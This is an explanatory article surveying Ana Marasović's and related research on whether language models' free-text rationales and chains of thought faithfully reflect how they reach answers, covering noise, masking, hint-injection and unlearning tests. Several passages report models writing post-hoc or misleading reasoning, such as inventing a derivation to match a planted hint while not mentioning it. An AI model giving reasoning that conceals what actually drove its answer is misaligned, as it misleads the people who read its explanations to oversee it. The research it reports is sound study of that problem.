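# Ana Marasović on plausible and faithful self-explanations by language models

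## What separates a plausible explanation from a faithful one?

Ana Marasović is an assistant professor at the University of Utah who works on natural language processing (NLP), the field of building and studying computer systems for human language. Much of her research concerns the explanations language models write for their own answers, and whether those explanations match how the models reached the answers. She came to Utah in 2022 after three years at the Allen Institute for AI (*Curriculum Vitae*, 2024). She was also one of seven researchers behind *Explanation in the Era of LLMs* (2024), a tutorial at the NLP conference NAACL.

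A language model computes its answers with millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can simply read the reason for an answer off those numbers. Having the model explain itself in a few sentences seems easier, but the value of that explanation depends on whether it is faithful or only plausible, a distinction the field was slow to make explicit.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation's *plausibility* is how convincing it seems to people, and its *faithfulness* is how accurately it represents the process that produced the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often confused the two and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge consults a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and takes the program's explanation to be the actual basis for its prediction. A convincing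 but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst kind, because legal consequences depend on it.

An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. The NAACL tutorial's slides give the example of a copy of the model's parameters, which is complete but doesn't help anyone understand the model. The opposite problem is more common in practice, and the slides describe many current explanations as "more plausible than faithful".

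Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg reasoned that anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's process would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would come to rely on the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides.

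It is harder to say what counts as evidence of faithfulness, because researchers have no agreed definition of a model's reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on working assumptions. One is that a model that gives similar answers to similar inputs reasons similarly about them, so a method that gives very different explanations for two such cases must be unfaithful. Such tests can expose failures well, but nearly every method will fail somewhere, since an explanation is an approximation and loses information. Labeling a method "faithful" or "unfaithful" is therefore of little use. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary by model, task or kind of input, and asking whether a method is faithful enough for its purpose.

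### Explanations in ordinary sentences

Much of the earlier research explained a model's answer by highlighting words in the input. That can work for a film review, where the word "horrendous" is evidence of a negative verdict, but it fails when the reason is not in the text. In a May 2022 guest lecture, *A Quick Tour of NLP Explainability*, Marasović gave the example of a question about where a frisbee in play is likely to be. The answer is "air", because frisbees are designed to skim through the air, but the question doesn't state that fact. A *free-text rationale*, an explanation in ordinary sentences, can include it. Marasović listed ease of comprehension as one advantage of such explanations and, as one drawback, that they "can be used to deceive users".

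A *self-explanation* is any explanation that a model writes for its own answer. In *Self-Explaining for Intuitive Interaction with AI*, a talk she gave at several universities in 2022, Marasović described the goal as models that "predict & elaborate on the prediction". The elaboration may come before or after the answer. A *chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), which Marasović co-wrote, defines it as a sequence of steps that the model "supposedly used", since the model may not have actually used them. In the tutorial's session on prompting, Chen and Lyu (2024) counted plausibility as a strength of free-text explanations and faithfulness as a weakness. They warned that such text creates a false impression that the model is interpreting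 itself.

### Why fluency is not evidence

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) set out the argument behind that warning in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. They studied T5, a model with 220 million parameters, which is small by today's standards, and trained separate copies for two tasks. In the first, the model answers multiple-choice questions that require common sense. In the second, natural language inference, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The human-written rationales come from the CoS-E dataset for the first task and E-SNLI for the second. CoS-E has three answer choices per question in version 1.0 and five in version 1.11.

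A *self-rationalizing model* is a single model trained to produce both an answer and a free-text rationale. For each training input, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct answer and a human-written rationale more probable. This rewards correct answers and human-sounding reasons, but it does not directly reward agreement between the reasons and whatever led the model to its answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues pointed out that a large model could learn to do both jobs well without relying on shared information in its parameters. For example, it might pick an answer because of a telltale word in the question, then produce the kind of rationale people write for such answers. The rationale would read equally well whether or not this had happened, so readers cannot tell from its fluency. The team that first trained T5 to explain itself acknowledged that the model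 "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

These models also write the answer before the rationale, so the words of the rationale cannot have helped produce the answer. At best, they describe how the model produced it.

This puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims the rationales are faithful, though it doesn't prove that they are unfaithful. Wiegreffe and colleagues held that, for a rationale to be faithful, it and the answer must at least depend on each other inside the model. They devised two tests of that association, and T5 passed both. They described the tests as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

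### Human explanations as a standard

A model's explanation can match what people write without being faithful. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations and treated a model's agreement with them as a measure of plausibility. The annotators were explaining why a label was right for an input, not describing any model, so a good account of why "air" is the correct answer is not evidence of why a particular model chose it.

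Human-written explanations are an uneven measure even of plausibility. Wiegreffe and Marasović cautioned against assuming that each case has one correct explanation, because a dataset with a single reference penalizes a model for giving a different but equally good explanation. Some of the references are also poor. In CoS-E v1.11, the sentence "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" appears as the incorrect explanation for 529 different questions, probably because of one annotator. Annotators also often explain labels that somebody else assigned, and if they are unsure of the label, their explanation may be only a guess.

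E-SNLI has better quality control, but its explanations largely follow 28 templates, each tied to a particular label, such as "X is another form of Y" for pairs where one sentence follows from the other. Wiegreffe and Marasović did not consider this a defect in itself, since some tasks have naturally structured explanations. But it illustrates the concern about self-rationalizing models, because a model could reach a label by any means, then choose a matching template and fill in the nouns.

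### The pipeline and what it loses

An obvious way to make the answer depend on the rationale is to use a *pipeline model*, which consists of two separate models. The first reads the input and writes a rationale, and the second answers from that rationale without seeing the rest of the input. Researchers called such systems faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that claims of built-in interpretability need to be checked. When Wiegreffe and colleagues compared pipelines with self-rationalizing models, they found two problems.

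A rationale may not contain enough information to answer the question. One question in CoS-E v1.0 is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the human rationale is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". The second model in the pipeline gets the rationale and the choices but not the question. A person can guess the question, but the annotator wrote the rationale to go with it. Without the question, the model has a different task, something like choosing the phrase that best matches a remark about hamburgers.

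Wiegreffe and colleagues measured the loss by training one T5 model to answer from human rationales alone and another to answer from the rationales and the original input. Adding the input raised accuracy by 12.21 percentage points on CoS-E v1.11, by 5.58 on CoS-E v1.0 and by 1.05 on E-SNLI. Poor machine writing cannot explain the gap, because people wrote these rationales. The gap is probably small for E-SNLI because its instructions asked annotators for self-contained explanations. Wiegreffe and Marasović argued that requiring this is a choice made in collecting the data, and that an explanation can be valid without being self-contained.

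The second problem is that the first model has to explain an answer without being given it. It must in effect guess the answer first, and if it guesses badly, the error carries over to the second model. Wiegreffe and colleagues took the model they had trained to answer from human rationales and gave it machine-written ones. On CoS-E v1.0, it answered correctly 62.00% of the time with the self-rationalizing model's rationales, against 53.47% with those from the pipeline's first model.

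| Accuracy (%) when answering from | CoS-E v1.11 | CoS-E v1.0 | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationale and original input | 80.84 | 90.42 | 98.72 |
| Human rationale alone | 68.63 | 84.84 | 97.67 |
| Self-rationalizing model's rationale alone | 53.15 | 62.00 | 90.52 |
| Pipeline's rationale alone | 45.45 | 53.47 | 89.11 |

The lower half of the table records how well a rationale points to the correct answer, not how faithful it is. A self-rationalizing model writes its answer before its rationale, so the rationale may simply repeat the answer. For the hamburger question, T5 produced the explanation that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do", which identifies the answer but explains very little. On CoS-E v1.0, adding human rationales to the question raised accuracy by 21.26 points, while adding the self-rationalizing model's rationales lowered it by 6.21 points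 and adding the pipeline's lowered it by 12.11.

A pipeline ensures that the second model's answer depends on the rationale, but it doesn't show how the first model came to write that rationale. If the first model has in effect already chosen the answer, the part of the process that most needs explaining is still hidden. Wiegreffe and colleagues judged pipelines a poor fit for reasoning tasks and instead tested self-rationalizing models, which had half the parameters and performed better.

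### Right answers for the right reasons

Human rationales might still be useful for training a self-rationalizing model, because they record the considerations people use to reach an answer. Learning to write them could push the model towards those considerations and away from shortcuts. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this idea in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that happens to go with an answer without justifying it. In the inference data, for instance, the word "sleeping" tends to occur in pairs labelled as contradictions. A model that has learned this pattern will score well on ordinary test questions but fail when the pattern points to the wrong answer.

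Ross and colleagues compared models trained only to answer questions with models trained to explain their answers too. They trained more than 700 models in total, starting from six models in the T5, BART and GPT-2 families with 140 to 774 million parameters. The number of training examples ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 for inference and from 1,000 to 7,598 for commonsense questions. They then tested the models on questions for which the shortcuts give wrong answers and, for inference, on two datasets that experts had designed to catch models relying on those shortcuts.

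On inference, learning to explain made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust when training data were scarce. It tended to make them less robust when data were plentiful, except for the larger BART model. Results for the T5 models were mixed, and on one of the expert datasets rationales hurt them at every quantity of data. The commonsense results were less consistent, and most of the gains there were about as large as the statistical error. Within each model family, the larger model generally benefited more.

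Where rationales helped, their content seems to have been the reason. Ross and colleagues shuffled the rationales, pairing each input with an explanation of some other input, to test whether any extra writing task would help by keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely. With 1,000 inference examples, the genuine rationales raised the larger BART model's accuracy on the hard questions by about 2 points, and the shuffled ones lowered it by about 2.5, though with a wide margin of error.

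A model can therefore learn something from human reasons when training data is scarce. With more data, the same training can make it rely more on shortcuts while still producing human-style explanations, much like the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. Ross and colleagues concluded that improving explainability can reduce robustness. They tested only models that write the rationale after the answer and left other ways of training with rationales to later work.

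## What can be learned by disturbing the input or removing the written reasoning?

Researchers can study how a model reaches its answers by changing its input and observing how its output changes. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this to find out whether the answers and rationales of their self-rationalizing T5 models depend on each other. A chain of thought allows a more direct experiment because it comes before the answer and researchers can shorten, alter or remove it.

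### Adding noise to the input

T5 first converts each input token (a word or part of a word) into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that the rest of the model uses. Wiegreffe and colleagues added random noise to these embeddings in a test they called *robustness equivalence*. They drew the noise from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero and raised its variance to make the noise stronger. If the noise degraded the rationale but not the answer, or the answer but not the rationale, the processes that produced them could not be strongly linked. A model passed if both outputs were stable under weak noise and both degraded under strong noise.

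Checking whether an answer has changed is easy. To score the rationales, the team again measured how much a model's accuracy improved when it received them along with the question. One of the researchers also rated a sample of rationales by hand and agreed with the automatic score 82.5% of the time.

On CoS-E v1.0, both outputs were stable up to a variance of 15 and unstable from 20. With a variance of 10, T5 still answered "have fun" to the question about eating a hamburger with friends, and explained that "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At 20 it gave no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". At 30 it kept repeating a phrase about indigestion. The other datasets gave similar results, so T5 passed the test.

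The result is weaker than it looks, partly because the score measures how well a rationale points to the *correct* answer. If noise led T5 to choose "indigestion" and explain that choice well, both the answer and the rationale would score badly. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledged that their score cannot distinguish a poor rationale from a good rationale for a wrong answer. Another reason is that noise with a variance of 20 left the model barely able to write English. With that much noise, the answer and the rationale would both fail even if unconnected processes produced them, because both processes would work from the same corrupted input.

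### Removing the words that matter most

The other test, *feature importance agreement*, checks whether the answer and the rationale rely on the same parts of the input. For each input token, Wiegreffe and colleagues calculated how strongly a tiny change in its embedding would affect the model's score for each word of its output. They added up these effects over the words of the answer to get the token's importance to the answer, and over the words of the rationale to get its importance to the rationale.

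They then masked the 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens that mattered most to one output, in both the training and the test data, and trained a new model on what was left. They retrained because a model that had never seen text with gaps might do badly for that reason alone. For comparison, they trained other models with the same share of tokens masked at random.

As a check on the method, they confirmed that masking the tokens most important to an output damaged that output more than random masking did. The test itself measured the damage to the other output. Masking the tokens most important to the rationale lowered answer accuracy more than random masking did, though less than masking the tokens most important to the answer. Masking the tokens important to the answer also damaged the rationales more than random masking did. The T5 models passed on all three datasets, although the test was fairly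 easy to pass, since a clear difference from random masking in one direction would have been enough.

Failing either test would have counted against the faithfulness of T5's rationales, but passing both does not establish it, so Wiegreffe and colleagues called the tests necessary but not sufficient. Suppose T5 chose "have fun" only because the word "friends" often accompanied cheerful answers in its training data, and then wrote a stock sentence about friends enjoying themselves. Removing "friends" would damage both the answer and the rationale, but the rationale would not mention the shortcut.

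### Answering without the chain of thought

The words of a chain of thought, unlike those of T5's rationales, can influence the answer, but they don't have to. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for *post-hoc* reasoning, which a model produces after its conclusion is settled. They cut short the chains of thought of a 175-billion-parameter model from the AI company Anthropic, or inserted mistakes into them, and then asked for the final answer. The effect varied widely by task. The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

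To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a cheaper measure that closely tracked the results of those experiments. The model answers each question twice, once with a chain of thought and once without:

unfaithfulness = (number of questions with the same answer both times) ÷ (number of questions)

If the chain of thought changes the answer, the model must have depended on it, and they considered this dependence necessary for faithfulness. If the answer is the same with or without the chain of thought, they saw "no strong reason" to believe that the reasoning is faithful.

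They applied the measure to a family of models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters. Unfaithfulness fell as model size increased to 13 billion parameters, then rose in larger models. They concluded that a model seems to produce faithful chains of thought only when it is capable enough for the task but not too capable. People who need faithful explanations might therefore have to accept lower accuracy.

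Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, checked whether this pattern holds for other models, using the same eight multiple-choice benchmarks and three families of models with public parameters: Llama 2, FLAN-T5 (with the related FLAN-UL2) and Pythia DPO.

Bentham and colleagues suspected that the small models' high unfaithfulness scores had little to do with reasoning. A model that cannot solve a problem may favor one letter. The slides for their NeurIPS talk show a model that answers D both before and after the choices are reordered. Such a model also tends to give the same letter with and without a chain of thought. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, correctly answered 22.8% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a science benchmark, which is about what guessing would achieve. Its answers were always the same with and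 without a chain of thought, so it scored as 100% unfaithful.

To correct for this habit, they shuffled the answer choices, had the model answer again without a chain of thought, and recorded how often it repeated its letter. They then divided by that rate:

normalized unfaithfulness = unfaithfulness ÷ (share of questions on which the model repeats its letter after a shuffle)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models both have an unfaithfulness score of 0.80. After the answer choices are shuffled, the first model picks the same letter 80% of the time and the second 25% of the time. Their normalized scores are 0.80 ÷ 0.80 = 1.0 and 0.80 ÷ 0.25 = 3.2. A preference for one letter could account for all the agreement in the first model, but much less of it in the second. The normalized score can exceed 1, so it is no longer a percentage of questions.

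The V appeared in only one of the three families:

| Model family | Parameters | Unfaithfulness as size increases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | Rises, with or without normalization |
| FLAN-T5 and FLAN-UL2 | 77 million to 20 billion | No clear trend within FLAN-T5; higher for FLAN-UL2, the largest model |
| Pythia DPO | 70 million to 2.8 billion | V-shaped, lowest at 1 billion; much shallower after normalization |

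On these benchmarks, the Pythia models scored lowest at 1 billion parameters, and Llama 2's scores seemed to start rising below 7 billion, so 13 billion was not a special size. On addition problems, however, Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter model scored lowest for both two-digit and three-digit numbers. If the best size depended on difficulty, as Lanham and colleagues had found, it should have been smaller for the easier sums. Bentham and colleagues compared only three sizes, so they could have missed a finer difference.

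### Why accurate models score as unfaithful

After normalization, the unfaithfulness scores closely followed accuracy. Bentham and colleagues found that a straight-line relationship with accuracy accounted for 2.5% of the variation in unfaithfulness before normalization (R² = 0.025) and 74% after (R² = 0.740).

Some of this relationship follows from arithmetic. A multiple-choice question has one correct answer, so a model that is right both with and without a chain of thought gives the same answer both times. On ARC-Easy, the largest Llama 2 model was right 92.35% of the time without a chain of thought and 91.80% with one. It must therefore have been right both ways on at least 84.15% of the questions (92.35 + 91.80 − 100), so its unfaithfulness score had to be at least that high, however much the chain of thought influenced its answers. Its actual score was 91.89%. The original metric obscured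 the relationship because very inaccurate models, which always chose the same letter, also scored high.

The normalization itself probably adds to the correlation, because it divides a model's score by how often the model repeats its letter after the choices are shuffled. An accurate model follows the correct answer to its new position, so with four choices it repeats its letter only about a quarter of the time, and the division multiplies its score by about four. The score of a model that nearly always picks the same letter hardly changes. In Bentham and colleagues' data, larger models did repeat their letters less often after a shuffle.

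However, division cannot be the whole explanation. In another version of the experiment, Bentham and colleagues did not divide, and they put the choices in a different order when they removed the chain of thought. The correlation was even stronger, with an R² of 0.862. This had been the main method in the first draft of the paper, where they reported an R² of 0.912 and found that reordering lowered some scores by as much as 73 percentage points. They later preferred normalization because, with reordering, the two runs differ in both the order of the choices and the presence of a chain of thought.

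Bentham and colleagues rejected the idea that a more accurate model automatically has less faithful reasoning. Highly capable models often write plausible chains of thought. If these were unfaithful wherever the models did well, the models would have to reason differently from people on every task they had mastered.

They suggested another explanation: a large model may already hold in its parameters the information that a chain of thought spells out, and use it even when not prompted to write it down. Removing the text would then leave the answer unchanged, but the text might still describe the process accurately, just as someone who can do a sum in their head can also write out the working correctly. Lanham and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc.

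This suggestion was still a hypothesis. To test it, Bentham and colleagues proposed finding the parameters that correspond to each reasoning step, altering them, and comparing the effect on the answer with the effect of altering random parameters. Their NeurIPS slides did not settle whether larger models are really less faithful or whether existing methods cannot find the evidence that they are faithful.

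### Planting a hint in the prompt

Many of the strongest claims that chains of thought are unfaithful come from experiments in which researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B and its chain of thought doesn't mention the professor, they count the chain of thought as unfaithful. Unlike the same-answer metric, this method gives researchers a known influence to look for.

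Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, drew on such experiments to argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. In one example, a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, and it invented a derivation that ended in 4. In the study they cited, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an injected answer only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also noted that transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, process information along many paths at once, so a single line of text can describe at most some of them.

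Barez and colleagues argued that a faithful chain of thought must be sound, affect the answer and be complete, meaning that it discloses all the relevant causes. A hint that changes the answer is clearly a relevant cause, though they did not require a description of every internal computation. They recommended continuing to use chains of thought for communication while checking them against experiments on the model's internal workings. In response to the hope that larger models will solve the problem, they cited evidence from Lanham and colleagues that faithfulness declines with size. That trend is based on the same-answer metric, so the objections of Bentham and colleagues weaken this part of their case, but not the evidence from hints, which does not depend on that metric.

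Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete but not unfaithful. They agreed that a few sentences cannot capture everything a transformer computes, but concluded that a chain of thought can omit one influence and still describe others accurately, so researchers shouldn't judge it by that omission alone. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that every explanation is an approximation. Bentham and colleagues had described hint tests as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, but if an explanation can omit the hint and still be faithful, passing such a test isn't necessary.

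Zaman and Srivastava supported their argument by testing three small models with three kinds of hint: the professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the prompt's formatting code, and black squares marking one option. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful in every setting. When they replaced these chains with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting, so the text had affected the answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

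Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 chains of thought per question and estimated the chance that at least one of several chains would mention the hint. With the professor's hint and sixteen chains, this chance was nearly 0.9 for one model and below 0.5 for the other two. With the other hints, sampling more chains made little difference. They took the rise with more samples as a sign that the models often use the hint but don't have room to mention it.

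That inference is doubtful, because a larger sample gives a better chance of at least one mention. If each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in sixteen would be about 0.9. Zaman and Srivastava replied to this objection that chance alone would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, apart from differences in the starting rate. But those differences could be enough to explain the uneven growth, since a hint that the model almost never mentions would show almost no growth. The experiment also didn't make any single chain of thought longer, so it doesn't establish that a shortage of space caused the omissions.

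Their experiment on cause and effect is more convincing. They took chains of thought that models had written after seeing a hint, but without mentioning it, and placed them after the original question, which had no hint. They then compared the probability of the hinted answer with its probability under the chain of thought the model had originally written without the hint. For the professor's hint, the difference was statistically distinguishable from zero for all three models on all three datasets. The hint also had a direct effect when they added it to the question and kept the original chain of thought. The hint therefore influenced the answer partly through the written reasoning and partly without it. The direct effect was generally larger for hints in formatting code, while the effect through the written reasoning was generally larger for black squares.

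However, written reasoning can affect a model's answer without revealing what influenced the reasoning. The invented trigonometry derivation might well lead a model to answer 4 even without the hint, but it would still give a false account of where the 4 came from. Barez and colleagues acknowledged that reasoning that affects the answer, though better than reasoning that doesn't, may still leave out relevant steps.

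Part of the dispute is therefore about definitions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats completeness as a separate requirement for faithfulness, since a chain of thought can be necessary for an answer and still omit important information. By that standard, many of the chains that Zaman and Srivastava defended are unfaithful. They did not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and they still considered hint tests useful for measuring whether a model reports a known influence. Whether the model reports it may be the more important question for someone reading a single chain of thought to find out if something improper swayed the answer.

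## Does erasing a reasoning step from the model's parameters give a better test?

Bentham and colleagues had proposed altering the parameters that correspond to each reasoning step to test whether a model uses the reasoning it writes. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, including Marasović, ran an experiment of this kind in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025). The paper received an Outstanding Paper award at the NLP conference EMNLP.

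### Contextual and parametric faithfulness

In one example, Tutek and colleagues asked a Llama 3 model whether the rapper Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its chain of thought began with the statement that Eminem is a skilled rapper, which doesn't necessarily make him good at math. They then repeated one of Lanham and colleagues' tests, in which a second model inserts a mistake into the reasoning. The altered sentence described Eminem as a talented mathematician who may not be good at rapping.

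Suppose the first model is given this text and still answers "no". It may have ignored the chain of thought, or it may have recovered the facts about Eminem from its parameters, in which case the original sentence could be an accurate account of its reasoning. If it switches to "yes", it may be following the text over the facts stored in its parameters, which reveals little about how it would have reached the answer on its own. Editing the text cannot distinguish these possibilities because it leaves those stored facts unchanged.

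Tutek and colleagues therefore distinguished two properties. *Contextual faithfulness* is how far the answer depends on the reasoning text in the model's context. *Parametric faithfulness* is how far the written reasoning matches what the model's parameters use to reach the answer. They argued that measuring parametric faithfulness requires intervening on the parameters. In their view, earlier studies, including Marasović's 2024 paper with Bentham and Stringham, had tested only contextual faithfulness "under the guise of faithfulness".

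Marasović was scheduled to give a talk titled *If You Want Reasoning, Look Inside* on October 10, 2025, at the *1st Workshop on the Application of LLM Explainability to Reasoning and Planning* in Montreal. The talk was to cover chains of thought and internal reasoning, and its subtitle mentioned unlearning and feature circuits (maps of how a model's internal features influence one another and the output). Women in AI Research's *All Episodes* lists a podcast interview with her from two days earlier, "Can We Trust AI Explanations?", about trust in AI systems and the challenges of evaluating them.

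### Unlearning one sentence at a time

Tutek and colleagues called their method Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps (FUR). The model first writes a chain of thought for a multiple-choice question, and a program splits it into sentences. The researchers then *unlearn* one sentence by training the model further to make that sentence less likely, while trying to preserve the model's other abilities. They repeat this for each sentence, starting from the original model each time.

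The training targets only content words, such as nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers, because unlearning every word had damaged the models' fluency in early trials. For each content word, the model receives the text that precedes it, and the training lowers the probability that the word comes next. Running ordinary training in reverse would also do this, but it would keep pushing the probability down without limit, and models often collapse as a result. Tutek and colleagues instead used a method called *negative preference optimization*, which minimizes this quantity:

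(2 ÷ β) × average of log(1 + (p_new ÷ p_old)^β)

Here p_old is the probability the original model gives the word, p_new is the probability the altered model gives it, and β is a constant, which they set to 0.1. As p_new approaches zero, the logarithm also approaches zero, so there is less and less to gain from lowering p_new further. A second term penalizes any change in the model's predictions on four sentences from its reasoning about other questions. The training alters only one matrix in each layer, of a type that earlier research found to act as a memory store.

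Unlearning can fail by removing too little or too much, so Tutek and colleagues checked three things. *Efficacy* is the proportional fall in the probability of the unlearned sentence:

efficacy = (probability before − probability after) ÷ probability before

They did not aim for an efficacy of 1, because a model that could no longer produce an ordinary English sentence would probably have lost its fluency too. *Specificity* is the share of 20 other questions from the same dataset that the altered model answers as before. They also tested a sample of the altered models on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, to check their general ability.

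Finally, the original model and each altered model answer the question directly, without a chain of thought. If allowed a chain of thought, an altered model would write different reasoning, and a new answer could come from that text rather than from the loss of knowledge.

The *hard score* is 1 if unlearning any sentence changes the answer, and 0 otherwise. The *soft score* applies to a single sentence and is the fall in the probability of the original answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers B with a probability of 0.70 and gives three sentences of reasoning:

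| Unlearned sentence | Probability of B afterwards | Answer afterwards | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.65 | B | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.30 | C | 0.40 |
| Third | 0.75 | B | −0.05 |

The hard score for this chain of thought is 1 because the model's answer changed after the researchers made it unlearn the second sentence. The soft scores rank the sentences by importance. In practice, such rankings hardly matched human ratings of how well each sentence supported the answer. A negative soft score means that unlearning the sentence made the model more confident in its original answer, which also happened in the real experiments.

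### How often the answers changed

Tutek and colleagues tested four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, on about 250 questions from each of five datasets. The questions cover subjects such as science, sports, health and law. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the answer changed, first after unlearning and then after a mistake in the text:

| Unlearning / inserted mistake (%) | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3 mini |
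|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 39.6 / 16.2 | 64.4 / 31.1 | 40.0 / 31.6 | 39.1 / 27.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.3 / 18.0 | 68.6 / 45.9 | 60.0 / 35.7 | 46.2 / 38.5 |
| Sports | 29.3 / 30.0 | 64.9 / 65.5 | 45.3 / 36.8 | 54.0 / 52.2 |
| StrategyQA | 30.7 / 32.3 | 71.0 / 48.3 | 48.2 / 30.2 | 22.2 / 49.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 68.5 / 25.0 | 85.7 / 32.9 | 44.4 / 30.3 | 29.1 / 31.9 |

Unlearning changed more answers than editing the text did in 15 of the 20 comparisons. Tutek and colleagues inferred that tests that edit the text may underestimate faithfulness. They could not confirm this directly because nobody knows the model's true reasoning process, so neither method can be checked against it.

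The hard score is generous because it counts a whole chain of thought as faithful if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer. Tutek and colleagues reasoned that one such sentence shows that the text has captured the gist of the model's reasoning. On the four datasets with results by sentence, unlearning a single sentence changed the answer only 8% to 32% of the time. Longer chains also have more chances to pass. On ARC-Challenge, the 3B Llama model wrote about seven sentences per question and the 8B model about four. The 3B model's hard score was 25 points higher, but its rate per sentence was only 4 points higher (23.8% against 19.8%).

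They also examined the reasoning that the altered models generated when prompted again. In one example, a single pass of unlearning moved all the probability from Llama 3 8B's original answer to two alternatives, and the new chain of thought was an argument against that original answer. To measure how common this was, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini compare the reasoning from before and after unlearning. It classified the two chains as supporting different answers in 66.7% to 94.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

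Those percentages come from a favorable selection of cases. Tutek and colleagues included only questions on which the altered model had changed its answer and gave the same new answer with and without a chain of thought. Reasoning that leads to a new answer will usually support it. The result still shows that, after unlearning, a model's reasoning seldom supports a different answer from the one it gives.

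The main results bear on the dispute over Lanham and colleagues' same-answer metric. FUR uses only questions that the original model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought, and the metric counts all of these as unfaithful. If unlearning a sentence from the chain changes the direct answer, the sentence may describe knowledge that the model was using all along, as Bentham and colleagues had supposed. But this interpretation holds only if the answer changed because the model lost that knowledge, not because unlearning damaged something else in the model.

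### Whether the score is a lower bound

Tutek and colleagues described the hard score as a lower bound on faithfulness. If the answer doesn't change, the reasoning may be unfaithful, but the unlearning may also have failed, or the model may have had another valid route to the same answer. The method therefore misses some faithful reasoning. But the score is a lower bound only if it doesn't also count unfaithful reasoning as faithful. Tutek and colleagues stated this condition when they wrote that each change of answer must come from a valid intervention.

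Their checks offer some support. Average specificity was at least 94.8% for every model and dataset, and average MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 0.3 points. Specificity was high partly because the researchers chose, for each model and dataset, the training strength with the highest efficacy that kept specificity at about 95% or above. Efficacy varied much more, from 11.0% to 72.1%.

They also found that answers changed more often when unlearning was more effective, with a correlation of 0.889, and took this as a sign that the chains of thought are generally faithful. The trial runs behind that correlation allow a less flattering explanation. These are the results for the 8B Llama model on 30 StrategyQA questions, from the weakest training to the strongest:

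| Efficacy (%) | Specificity (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 99.2 | 6.7 |
| 16.0 | 98.2 | 10.0 |
| 39.4 | 94.8 | 33.3 |
| 69.5 | 78.9 | 86.7 |
| 77.0 | 67.4 | 90.0 |
| 80.6 | 59.5 | 96.7 |

Stronger training removes more of the target sentence, but it also changes more of the model's answers to other questions. General damage to the model would produce a similar correlation. Tutek and colleagues acknowledged that stronger unlearning harms the model, and expected more precise techniques to solve this problem.

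A more direct check, similar to the random-parameter control that Bentham and colleagues had proposed, is to unlearn something that shouldn't matter and see whether the answer changes anyway. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, added two controls to FUR. In the first, they replaced the target sentence with an irrelevant one of similar length, taken from the model's reasoning about other questions. In the second, they shuffled the words of the target sentence, which destroys its meaning but keeps its vocabulary. They ran these controls on three Llama 3 models and four of the five datasets:

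| Answers changed after unlearning (%, average) | Real sentence | Irrelevant sentence | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 67.6 | 45.6 | 51.0 |
| 8 billion parameters | 36.3 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| 70 billion parameters | 22.8 | 20.9 | 20.4 |

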